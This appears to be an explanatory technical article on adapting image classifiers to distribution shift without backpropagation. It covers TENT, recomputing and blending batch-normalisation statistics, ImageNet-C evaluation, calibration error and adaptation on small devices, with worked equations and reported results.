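# Adapting models to shifted test data without backpropagation

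## Distribution shift and adaptation without gradients

Test-time adaptation changes a trained model's behaviour while it is in use, using the unlabelled data it receives. It addresses distribution shift, a common problem in which a model's inputs differ from the data it was trained on, called the source data. The best-known methods rely on backpropagation, which works backwards from a loss to compute gradients, the rates at which the loss changes with each parameter. Other methods use only forward passes, the ordinary computation of an output from an input.

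Image classification is the usual example, where noise or fog can change a picture's appearance while the objects in it stay the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) reported in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, classified 76.1% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. In *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024) reported that a ResNet-50 classified only 3.0% of images correctly under heavy Gaussian noise, of the kind that appears in low light. They also tested a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors. It classified 56.8% of images correctly under the same noise and 65.7% in heavy fog.

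### Covariate shift and label shift

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label, $p_S$ for the source distribution and $p_T$ for the distribution of the test data. The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors in either of two ways. One pairs the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, with the probability of each label for a given input, $p(y\mid x)$. The other pairs the class frequencies, $p(y)$, with the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x\mid y)$. The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, give the standard definitions. Under covariate shift the inputs change while the relation of label to input stays the same:

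$$p_S(x)\neq p_T(x),\qquad p_S(y\mid x)=p_T(y\mid x).$$

Under label shift the class frequencies change while the inputs within each class keep their distribution:

$$p_S(y)\neq p_T(y),\qquad p_S(x\mid y)=p_T(x\mid y).$$

Fog and sensor noise are examples of covariate shift. Label shift occurs in medical screening when a disease becomes more or less common but still looks the same on a scan.

Under pure label shift, Bayes' rule gives the exact correction, which is to multiply each class probability by $p_T(y)/p_S(y)$ and rescale so that the results sum to one. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a patient a 50% chance of a disease that affected 10% of the source patients. If only 1% of the new patients have it, the corrected figure is about 8%. Covariate shift has no such simple correction. The true relation between input and label still holds, but the network learned only an approximation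 to it, which can fail away from the source data. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, illustrate this with a linear classifier that follows a wavy class boundary over only a limited range of inputs.

The two definitions can overlap. If each image fully determines its label, a change in class frequencies leaves $p(y\mid x)$ unchanged and so satisfies both. Real shifts also tend to combine both kinds of change. When a car drives from a sunny city into snowy countryside, its camera records degraded images with fewer pedestrians and more tractors. A method that corrects for one change may respond wrongly to the other.

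### The path from input to prediction

Normalisation layers keep a network's intermediate values on a standard scale. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, uses a mean and variance for each channel, and at test time these are normally the values saved from training. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, computes its statistics from each input separately, so it has no stored values to go out of date.

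The last layer before the classifier produces the feature, a vector $h$. In a vision transformer this is usually the final state of the class token, an extra vector that travels through the layers with the image patches. A linear classifier holds one weight vector $w_c$ and one constant $b_c$ for each class $c$. It computes the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$z_c=w_c^{\top}h+b_c,\qquad p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

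Each $w_c$ thus acts as a template that the classifier compares with the feature. A prototype, which is a vector representing a class, can serve as the template instead. It is usually the mean of the features assigned to that class. Test data have no labels, so a method must assign features by pseudo-label, the model's own prediction. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes the usual safeguard against wrong pseudo-labels, which is to rank predictions by confidence and average only the features with the most confident predictions.

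When a distribution shift moves the features, the templates learned in training do not change. A method can move the features back, move the templates to match the shifted features, or change something else on the path from input to prediction.

| Place | Change that needs no gradient | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Input sequence of a transformer | Add a prompt, a few adjustable vectors | An insertion point before the first layer, and the outputs |
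| Batch-normalisation layers | Recompute the mean and variance on test data | The layers' internal values |
| Feature $h$ | Add an offset that moves test features towards source features | Features, and often their source mean |
| Classifier weights $w_c$ | Substitute prototypes built from test features | Features and predictions |
| Logits or probabilities | Reweight classes, or make similar inputs agree | Outputs, and for some methods features |

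### Why backpropagation is costly, and sometimes impossible

The main cost is memory. Consider a linear layer that turns an activation $a_i$ into $a_{i+1}=a_iW+b$. For a loss $L$, Cai, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *TinyTL*, write its backward pass as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{i+1}}W^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=a_i^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{i+1}},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{i+1}}.$$

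The gradient for $W$ contains the layer's input, $a_i$, so the program must store that input from the forward pass until the backward pass returns to the layer. It must do this for every layer it updates and every image in the batch. Plain inference can discard an activation as soon as later layers have finished with it. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *SURGEON* that stored activations can take up more than 80% of the memory used in adaptation.

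Updating only a few parameters does not remove this memory requirement. A normalisation layer multiplies its standardised input $\bar{x}$ by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. The gradient for $\gamma$ contains $\bar{x}$, so the program has to store $\bar{x}$ even though $\gamma$ has few entries. The gradient for $\beta$ does not need $\bar{x}$. Cai and colleagues argue more generally that updating fewer parameters does not necessarily make training memory-efficient.

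Backpropagation can be made to use less memory. A program can discard activations and recompute them during the backward pass, which takes extra computation. It can also process a batch one image at a time and add up the gradients before making an update. *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023) reports that this second technique, gradient accumulation, cut peak memory on a vision transformer more than fourteenfold with the same results. It suits layer normalisation, which treats each image separately, but it can't save memory in the same way with batch normalisation, which needs the whole batch together. Memory is therefore the strongest reason to avoid gradients when batches are large or the network uses batch normalisation.

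Some deployed models cannot be adapted by backpropagation at all. Engineers often quantise a model before release, storing its numbers at lower precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. Rounding is a step function with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so useful gradients vanish on their way through the layers. Niu, Miao and colleagues add that some specialised chips have the parameters built into the hardware, so the weights cannot be changed even if the gradient is known. *FOZO* (2026) points to black-box models, which users reach through an interface that returns outputs but no gradients.

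These obstacles leave different options for adaptation. A chip with fixed weights may still accept an altered input, but when an interface returns only probabilities, there is little to adjust except those probabilities.

### TENT, the gradient-based comparator

Most work on forward-only adaptation measures itself against TENT, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tent*. TENT adapts a model by making its predictions more confident. Its loss is the prediction entropy

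$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and an entropy of 0.83. Raising the first logit to 4 lifts its probability to 0.94 and cuts the entropy to 0.27.

For each batch, TENT

1. runs a forward pass in which every batch-normalisation layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch in place of the source values;
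2. outputs the predictions and computes their average entropy;
3. runs a backward pass and updates the scale and shift of each normalisation layer, $\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta\,\partial H/\partial\gamma$ and $\beta\leftarrow\beta-\eta\,\partial H/\partial\beta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

All other weights stay fixed, and the updated parameters make up less than 1% of the model. Because the update follows the prediction, it affects only the next batch. A model with layer normalisation has no batch statistics to replace, so TENT changes only the scales and shifts.

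The method assumes that confident predictions are mostly correct. As evidence, Wang and colleagues report that on corrupted images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and entropy rose with the strength of the corruption. But entropy does not depend on the labels, so a model that assigns every image to the same class with complete certainty gets the best possible score, an entropy of zero. Sharing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ across a batch makes this outcome harder to reach than with a single image, but still possible.

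### Closed-form methods and derivative-free search

Methods that avoid the backward pass fall into two families. Closed-form methods compute a correction directly from statistics or predictions. For example, if the mean feature of the test data has moved away from the source mean, the method subtracts the difference. These methods usually need only one forward pass per input. The family also includes LAME, an output correction by Boudiaf and colleagues, although it uses a short iterative procedure to refine the class probabilities of the current batch. LAME does not search over the model's parameters.

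Derivative-free search keeps the idea of a loss and gives up the gradient. It tries several settings of a prompt or a small set of parameters, computes the loss of each by a forward pass, and moves towards the better ones. An evolution strategy draws a population of candidates, ranks them by loss, and shifts its sampling distribution towards the winners. Another approach perturbs the parameters $\theta$ in a random direction $\epsilon$ with a small step $c$ and computes

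$$\frac{L(\theta+c\,\epsilon)-L(\theta)}{c},$$

which estimates the slope of the loss in that direction from two forward passes. Either way, search becomes harder as the number of adjustable values grows. This is why such methods often adjust a prompt of a few thousand numbers and leave the millions of weights in the network alone.

Niu, Miao and colleagues argue that closed-form methods have limited learning capacity because they do not use the model's feedback on test samples to optimise any learnable parameters. Search uses that feedback, but it needs extra forward passes, depends on a loss that may be misleading, and has more settings to get wrong than a closed-form correction.

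### Evaluation choices that change the result

*Tempora* (2026) follows a typical protocol, every part of which makes adaptation easier. It uses batches of 64 images in random order, tests one type of corruption at a time, and resets to the source model before each new corruption.

Many methods estimate a mean or variance from the batch, and the estimate is poor when the batch contains only a few images. Batch size also affects delay, since a system that receives images one at a time must wait to fill a batch or keep a record of earlier images. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares batches of 32, 128 and 512.

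A reset discards whatever the model has absorbed, including its errors, while continual adaptation carries everything forward. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) object in *RDumb* that resetting for each corruption has little relevance to a deployed system, which has to stay stable for a long time. They considered the usual continual test, which joins 15 corruptions end to end, too short and too abrupt. They built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual test, in which one corruption fades out while another fades in. The term "episodic" can mean a reset after every input or only after every corruption. Press and colleagues use "collapse" to mean accuracy below that of the unadapted model, whereas other authors use it for a model that predicts a single class for everything.

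The order of the stream also matters. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the mild setting with streams that mix several corruptions, arrive in very small batches, or have class frequencies that change over time. Class frequencies change in video, for example, because neighbouring frames show the same objects. A batch full of one class has unusual statistics even when the images are uncorrupted, and a method that attributes the difference to covariate shift will make an unnecessary correction.

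Methods also differ in how much information about the source data they need. Some use only the model and the test stream, while others require source statistics, such as the mean feature, which someone must record before deployment. Niu, Miao and colleagues found that 32 unlabelled source images were enough for ImageNet, but even these may be unavailable for a third-party model released without any data.

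*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) argues that choosing learning rates and other settings using test labels produces over-optimistic results. The ranking of methods changes when the settings are chosen without labels.

### ImageNet-C and expected calibration error

The usual benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying artificial corruptions to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. It has 15 types in four groups:

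- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. The benchmark's rules discourage training on the corruptions because the aim is to test how a model performs on corruptions absent from its training data.

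ImageNet-C scores from different papers are not always comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, because some corruptions are harder than others. Wang and colleagues averaged plain error over all five severities, while many later papers report accuracy at severity 5 alone. In its standard form, the benchmark tests covariate shift but not label shift, because every copy contains the same 1,000 classes in equal numbers. Researchers must reorder or subsample the images to introduce label shift.

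Accuracy leaves out whether a model's confidence deserves trust, and for a method like TENT, which raises confidence deliberately, that is a serious omission. Expected calibration error fills the gap. To compute it, sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there, and weight each gap by the size of the bin:

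$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 90% and are right 80% of the time, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 60% and are right 55% of the time. The calibration error is then $0.6\times10+0.4\times5=8$ percentage points. Lower is better, but the error should be read alongside accuracy, because a classifier that gives each of 1,000 equally common classes a probability of 0.1% has a calibration error near zero and is right on only about one in a thousand images.

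## Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics on test data

In a network with batch normalisation, the simplest adaptation is to replace the stored means and variances with ones measured on the test data, leaving the learned weights unchanged. This is also the first step of TENT and often accounts for most of TENT's gain. *Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift* (You, Li and Zhao, 2021) reports that the error on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 43.5% without adaptation, 20.4% with recomputed statistics and 18.6% with TENT. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, the corresponding errors were 59.5%, 49.9% and 44.0%.

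### The formula and its weak point

Let $x_{ihw}$ be the activation of one channel for image $i$ at row $h$ and column $w$. During training, a batch-normalisation layer takes a batch of $n$ images of height $H$ and width $W$ and computes

$$\mu=\frac{1}{nHW}\sum_{i,h,w}x_{ihw},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{nHW}\sum_{i,h,w}(x_{ihw}-\mu)^2.$$

It then standardises each activation and applies the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

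$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The layer also keeps a running average of the batch statistics, and at test time this frozen average replaces $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. A prediction then no longer depends on the other images in the batch, but this assumes that test activations have the same mean and variance as training activations.

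Suppose a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on the source data, but mean 3 and variance 4 on the test data. If the layer keeps its source statistics, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, it passes the test values on unchanged. The next operation is often a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If the activations are normally distributed, half of the source values are positive and pass through the ReLU, compared with 93% of the test values. Later layers therefore receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

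The mismatch can grow with depth. In *Delving into the Estimation Shift of Batch Normalization in a Network*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) define "estimation shift" as the difference between a layer's stored statistics and the correct ones for the test set. They measured it in a 20-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, which they trained on only 32 to 1,024 images so that the training and test distributions differed. The difference tended to be larger in deeper layers, because each wrongly standardised layer distorts the input to the next. With 32 training images, the test error was 73.0% with batch normalisation and 57.7% without it. When they replaced every other batch-normalisation layer with group normalisation, which standardises each image separately, the estimation shift no longer accumulated across layers.

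### Adaptive batch normalisation

In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) proposed the basic remedy, adaptive batch normalisation (AdaBN). They hypothesised that a network's weights contain knowledge about labels, while its batch-normalisation statistics reflect the particular dataset. To test the claim about statistics, they passed batches from two image collections with the same classes through one network and recorded the means and variances. A linear classifier given only these numbers could tell almost perfectly which collection a batch came from.

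In outline, AdaBN

1. passes the unlabelled target images through the network as far as a batch-normalisation layer;
2. computes the mean and variance of each channel over all these images;
3. standardises the activations with the new values, keeping the learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$;
4. continues to the next layer, whose inputs now include the correction.

The gains varied widely. On Office-31, which contains pictures of office objects from three sources, average accuracy over six source-target pairs rose from 75.5% to 76.7%, although accuracy fell slightly on three of the pairs. The improvement was much larger for a model trained to find clouds in images from one satellite and tested on images from two others. The overlap between predicted and true cloud regions rose from 39.0% to 64.5% for one satellite and from 14.5% to 29.7% for the other. Li and colleagues also found that statistics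 from just one batch of 64 images gave better results than the source statistics.

The original AdaBN collects the target images before predicting, so it suits an archive better than a live stream. In 2020, two groups concurrently tried recomputing the statistics from only the current test batch, and tested this on corrupted images.

### Blending source and test statistics

Statistics from a few images are noisy. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore combine them with the source statistics, which they treat as if they came from $N$ additional images. They call $N$ a pseudo sample size. To see where the weights come from, let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the observed values for $n$ test images, with mean $\mu_t$, and add $N$ imaginary observations at the source mean $\mu_s$. The value $\mu$ that fits all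 of them best minimises

$$N(\mu-\mu_s)^2+\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu-x_i)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the blended mean, and Schneider and colleagues use the same weights for the variance:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N\mu_s+n\mu_t}{N+n},\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{N\sigma_s^2+n\sigma_t^2}{N+n}.$$

The source statistics thus have the weight $N/(N+n)$ and the test statistics $n/(N+n)$.

With $N=0$ the layer uses only the test statistics, and as $N$ grows it approaches its unadapted behaviour. The blended variance is an average of two variances, so it is smaller than the variance of the pooled data, which also includes a term for the distance between the two means.

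Take the channel from before, with source mean 0 and variance 1, and test mean 3 and variance 4. With $N=16$ and $n=64$, the source gets a weight of 0.2 and the test batch 0.8. The blended mean is $0.8\times3=2.4$, and the blended variance is $0.2\times1+0.8\times4=3.4$. An activation of 5 then becomes

$$\frac{5-2.4}{\sqrt{3.4}}\approx1.41.$$

Without adaptation, the normalised activation would stay at 5, and with the true test statistics it would become $(5-3)/2=1$. If the batch held a single image with the same mean and variance, the source statistics would get a weight of 16/17, and the activation would fall only to about 4.45.

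The best $N$ depends on the size of the shift. If the test activations are independent draws and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ now stand for their true mean and variance, the expected squared error of the blended mean is

$$\left(\frac{N}{N+n}\right)^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2+\frac{n}{(N+n)^2}\,\sigma_t^2.$$

The first term is the bias from keeping part of the source mean, and the second is the noise from using a small sample. Their sum is smallest at $N=\sigma_t^2/(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$, whatever the batch size. In the example this is less than 1, so $N=16$ keeps the estimate too close to the source. $N=16$ would be the best choice if the shift were a quarter of a standard deviation. Both terms appear in a bound that Schneider and colleagues derive on the distance between the blended and true statistics. Based on theory and experiment, they suggest an $N$ between 8 and 128 when fewer than 32 test images are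 available.

### Results on corrupted images

Schneider and colleagues divided each corrupted copy of the ImageNet validation set into batches and had the model normalise using statistics from the whole batch. They scored it by mean corruption error, which measures error relative to AlexNet's. For a ResNet-50, the score fell from 76.7% without adaptation to 65.0% with batches of eight and 62.2% with all 50,000 images. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.6% and 50.7%, respectively.

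When the model used test statistics alone, it needed about eight images to outperform the unadapted model, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32. With the source statistics blended in, even one image lowered the corruption error to 71.4%. Across 25 network architectures, the correction helped every family, typically by about 10 points. It also helped models trained to resist corruption. For one of the best, trained with two forms of heavy data augmentation, corruption error fell from 53.6% to 45.4%.

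A ResNet-50 trained with group normalisation instead of batch normalisation had a corruption error of 72.4%, which is better than the unadapted batch-normalised model but 10 points worse than the adapted one. Schneider and colleagues suggest that a shift still occurs inside such networks, but that it is spread through the weights and so is harder to correct. Later methods for these networks shift the features instead.

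Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, used the current batch's statistics with no source term. Their ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 60.28%. They too found that large batches were unnecessary, since the improvement beyond 100 images was marginal. When they computed the statistics on the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches, performance fell only slightly. The benefit therefore comes mainly from matching the statistics to the kind of shift. If the shift is steady, a system can compute the statistics once and then classify each image independently.

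Nado and colleagues were mainly interested in calibration, because networks tend to be overconfident on shifted data. Recomputing the statistics made predictions on ImageNet-C slightly less confident and, at a given level of confidence, more often correct. TENT's gradient steps, by contrast, raise confidence. Nado and colleagues also found that correcting only the last batch-normalisation layer gave worse results than leaving the model unchanged, which fits the finding that errors build up through the earlier layers.

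### Assumptions and failures

The method is exact for one simple kind of shift. Suppose the new conditions turn each activation $x$ of a channel into $ax+b$, with $a>0$. The mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation $a\sigma$, so standardising with the test statistics gives

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

which is what the layer would have produced on source data. Nothing of the kind holds when a shift mixes channels together or destroys the information that separates the classes. Li and colleagues considered correcting the correlations between channels as well, but a batch usually has fewer images than the layer has channels, and the covariance matrix then cannot be inverted.

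The batch must also represent the test population. Tiny batches and batches dominated by one class do not, and an attacker can exploit the dependence on the batch by inserting malicious samples. Mixed conditions also cause problems, because an average over fog, noise and blur describes none of them well. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, almost all of the gain disappeared. Nado and colleagues mixed as many as 19 types of corruption and still found better calibration with test-batch statistics than with training statistics.

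Results on other datasets show that the effect of recomputing the statistics depends strongly on the type of shift. The table gives accuracy with the stored training statistics and with statistics recomputed on the test data. The model is a ResNet-50 except on ImageNet-A, where it is a DenseNet-121.

| Test data | Training statistics | Test statistics | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 39.2% | 50.7% | Schneider and colleagues |
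| ImageNet-C, all corruptions shuffled | 38.9% | 39.1% | Schneider and colleagues |
| ImageNet-R: art, cartoons and other renditions | 36.2% | 40.1% | Schneider and colleagues |
| ObjectNet: everyday objects in unusual settings | 21.8% | 24.0% | Schneider and colleagues |
| ImageNet-V2: a newly collected ImageNet test set | 62.0% | 58.3% | Nado and colleagues |
| ImageNet-A: photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 1.8% | 1.9% | Nado and colleagues |
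| PACS: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 85.3% | 83.7% | You and colleagues |
| Office-Home: objects in four visual styles | 66.5% | 63.9% | You and colleagues |
| VLCS: four photograph collections | 77.2% | 57.9% | You and colleagues |

ImageNet-V2 closely resembles the original test set, so the training statistics are still accurate and recomputing them adds only sampling noise. Schneider and colleagues found that both sets of statistics gave similar accuracy on this dataset when the batch was large. Nado and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics reduced expected calibration error from 8.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although accuracy declined.

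You and colleagues report that replacing the statistics can hurt even with batches of 200, so sampling noise doesn't explain the losses on the last three datasets. They argue that the weights were trained together with the source statistics and no longer match when the statistics change. They trained a new classifier on the adapted features using the true labels, and it made fewer errors than one trained on the unadapted features. The adapted features therefore still contained the useful information, but the original classifier could not fully use it.

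Their remedy is to blend the source and test statistics with a fixed source weight, 0.9 for classification and 0.7 for segmentation, which labels every pixel. With a batch of 64, a weight of 0.9 corresponds to $N=576$, far above the range that Schneider and colleagues suggest. Blending turned the losses into small gains, with accuracies of 87.9% on PACS, 68.4% on Office-Home and 77.8% on VLCS. A segmentation model trained on scenes from the video game GTA5 and tested on real streets improved far more, as its average overlap with the true regions rose from 28.4% to 43.9%.

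Pre-training on very large datasets can also remove the benefit. Schneider and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics of a ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network, reduced its corruption error from 66.6% to 56.7% when it had been trained on ImageNet alone. When it had first been trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the error barely changed, from 51.7% to 51.6%, and in a larger version it rose from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues saw a similar loss in a model pre-trained on 300 million images. They suspect that these images included many resembling the corruptions, in which case the stored statistics would be better than those computed from a small test batch.

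### Aligned features and accuracy without labels

Recomputing the statistics changes the direction of features as well as the spread of individual channels. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared the features of clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images. For each class, they computed the cosine similarity between the mean clean feature and the mean noisy feature, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Averaged over several architectures, it rose from 0.69 to 0.99 after the statistics were recomputed. The similarity of the covariance matrices rose from 0.75 to 0.97. After adaptation, clean and noisy features therefore differed mostly in scale.

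This regularity makes it possible to estimate accuracy on the test data without labels. Consider two classes, $y=\pm1$, whose features follow normal distributions with means $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy

$$A_S=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the shift only multiplies the means by $a$ and the covariance by $b^2$, the quantity in brackets is multiplied by $a/b$. The test accuracy $A_T$ therefore satisfies

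$$\Phi^{-1}(A_T)=\frac{a}{b}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_S)$$

for every such classifier. On this transformed scale, all the models lie on one straight line. With a slope of 0.75, for example, a source accuracy of 95% corresponds to a test accuracy of about 89%. Kim and colleagues predicted a slope of 0.751 from the features of the adapted models, and the measured slope was 0.758.

The slope is unknown without test labels, but one can estimate it from how often pairs of models give the same answer. Agreement needs no labels, and in practice it often follows nearly the same line as accuracy, a pattern called agreement-on-the-line. The procedure is to

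1. measure how often pairs of models agree on source data and on test data;
2. fit a line to these agreement rates on the transformed scale;
3. measure each model's accuracy on labelled source data;
4. use the line to convert that figure into an estimate for the test data.

For many shifts, unadapted models do not lie close enough to a line for this to work. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, $R^2$, which measures how well a line fits, was below 0.4 for both accuracy and agreement. Recomputing the statistics raised both values to 0.99. Across all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the average error of the accuracy estimate fell from 5.9 to 0.9 percentage points, but on ImageNet-C it rose slightly, from 5.95 to 6.09 points. The procedure also needs several models and some labelled source data, although 5% of the original source data worked nearly as well as all of it.

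### Streams and small devices

*Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (Touko, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to data that arrive one sample at a time on cheap hardware. Its network has about 50,000 parameters and recognises hand grasps from electrical signals in the forearm, which change from day to day as electrodes move and muscles tire. The network keeps a running mean and variance of the new session and blends them with the source statistics. After $t$ samples, the new statistics have weight $\min(1,\kappa t/T)$, where $T$ is the expected length of the session and $\kappa$ sets the speed of adaptation. With $\kappa=1$, the source statistics have no weight by the end of the session, whereas in the formula with $N$ they always keep some.

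*LeanTTA* (Dong, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) adapts to each image separately and then resets, so errors cannot accumulate. At each layer, it blends the image's statistics with the source statistics. It then measures how far the blended mean lies from the source mean, relative to the source variance, and moves the blended statistics back towards the source if the distance is large. This reverses the rule derived above, which gives the source statistics less weight when the true shift is larger. LeanTTA's approach may still make sense for a single image, because unusual statistics can come from the image's content as well as from corruption.

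Dong and colleagues tested LeanTTA with a ResNet-18 on streams in which the corruption changed with every image. It raised accuracy from 76.3% to 79.1% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 34.1% to 37.1% on ImageNet-C. TENT's accuracy fell to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet-C with single images, and with batches of 64 it still did worse than the unadapted model. But when the corruption changed gradually, TENT with batches of 64 reached 45.4% on ImageNet-C, while LeanTTA stayed at 37.1%. An 8-bit version of LeanTTA used 11.2 MB of memory, compared with 101 MB for TENT with batches of 64.

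Deployment on the smallest chips creates another obstacle. To save computation, engineers usually fold each batch-normalisation layer into the convolution before it. If the convolution has weights $W$ and no constant term, the folded version has

$$W'=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\,W,\qquad b'=\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}.$$

The output is the same, but $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ no longer exist as separate values that a program could replace. *FORGE* (Rehan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that recomputing the statistics of an 8-bit model improved accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 20.1 points before the layers were folded together, but gave no improvement afterwards.

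FORGE restores the correction by working on the output of the folded convolution. On clean data, each channel of that output has mean $\beta$ and standard deviation $|\gamma|$, so it is enough to save these two numbers before folding. At test time, FORGE keeps running estimates $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\sigma^2$ of the output's mean and variance and computes

$$\hat{x}=|\gamma|\,\frac{x-\bar\mu}{\sqrt{\bar\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta.$$

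Gaussian noise had shifted the mean of one channel by 1.8 standard deviations, and the correction brought it back to within 0.06 of a standard deviation. Accuracy over all corruptions rose by 20.9 points from 50.4%. TENT gained 24.9 points, but on a 32-bit model with its batch-normalisation layers intact. When images are processed one at a time, the running estimates must change more slowly, or they follow the content of each image.

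Not every layer needs the correction. Rehan and colleagues obtained 93% of the benefit by adapting three of 21 layers, selected using other corruptions. Dong and colleagues folded the deeper half of their network and adapted only the shallower half. This reduced processing time per image from 0.18 to 0.12 seconds, while accuracy dropped by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on ImageNet-C. FORGE's correction took 21.9 milliseconds on an ESP32-S3, a low-cost microcontroller, and added 6.8% to the energy used for inference.

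## When a test batch misrepresents the data

Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics only works if the batch has roughly the same mix of classes and conditions as the rest of the test data. This condition fails when a batch has few images, one class dominates it, it mixes several domains, or the test stream is ordered rather than shuffled. Normalisation then removes information that the classifier needs, and accuracy can fall far below that of the unadapted model.

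### How class skew erases class evidence

A channel's activations might average 0 for class A and 2 for class B. The training data contained equal numbers of each, so the stored mean is 1, and later layers learned to associate negative values with A and positive values with B after subtracting this mean. If a share $q$ of a test batch belongs to B, the batch mean is $2q$. Subtracting the batch mean instead puts class A at $-2q$ and class B at $2-2q$.

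| Test batch | Batch mean | Class A after centring | Class B after centring |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half A, half B | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 10% A, 90% B | 1.8 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| B only | 2 | absent | 0 |

The classes are as far apart as before, but zero no longer separates them. Suppose each class's activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then about 2% of B's activations fall below zero in the balanced batch, 34% in the batch that is 90% B, and half in the batch of B alone. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation rescales these values but moves none of them across zero. Subtracting the stored mean instead of the batch mean would have kept the figure at 2% in all three batches.

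The batch mean alone is not enough to detect the mistake. A mean of 1.8 could equally come from a balanced batch in which fog had raised every activation by 0.8, and subtracting the mean would then be correct. The remedies therefore use other information, such as the source statistics, earlier images or the model's predictions.

Small batches are often skewed by chance. If two classes are equally common, a random batch of four contains only one of them an eighth of the time, and a batch of one always does. When a single image is normalised with its own statistics, each channel's average over the image equals the learned shift $\beta$, whatever the image shows. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) call this removal of useful differences "over-whitening" in *NOTE*.

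### One or a few samples

In *TTN*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how error depends on batch size, using a 40-layer convolutional network and the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives error rates in per cent for batches of 200, four and one.

| Statistics used | CIFAR-10: 200 | 4 | 1 | CIFAR-100: 200 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Source only | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 46.8 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
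| Test batch only | 14.5 | 26.3 | 90.0 | 39.3 | 59.1 | 99.0 |
| Blend of Schneider and colleagues | 12.2 | 14.5 | 16.1 | 36.6 | 41.2 | 44.0 |
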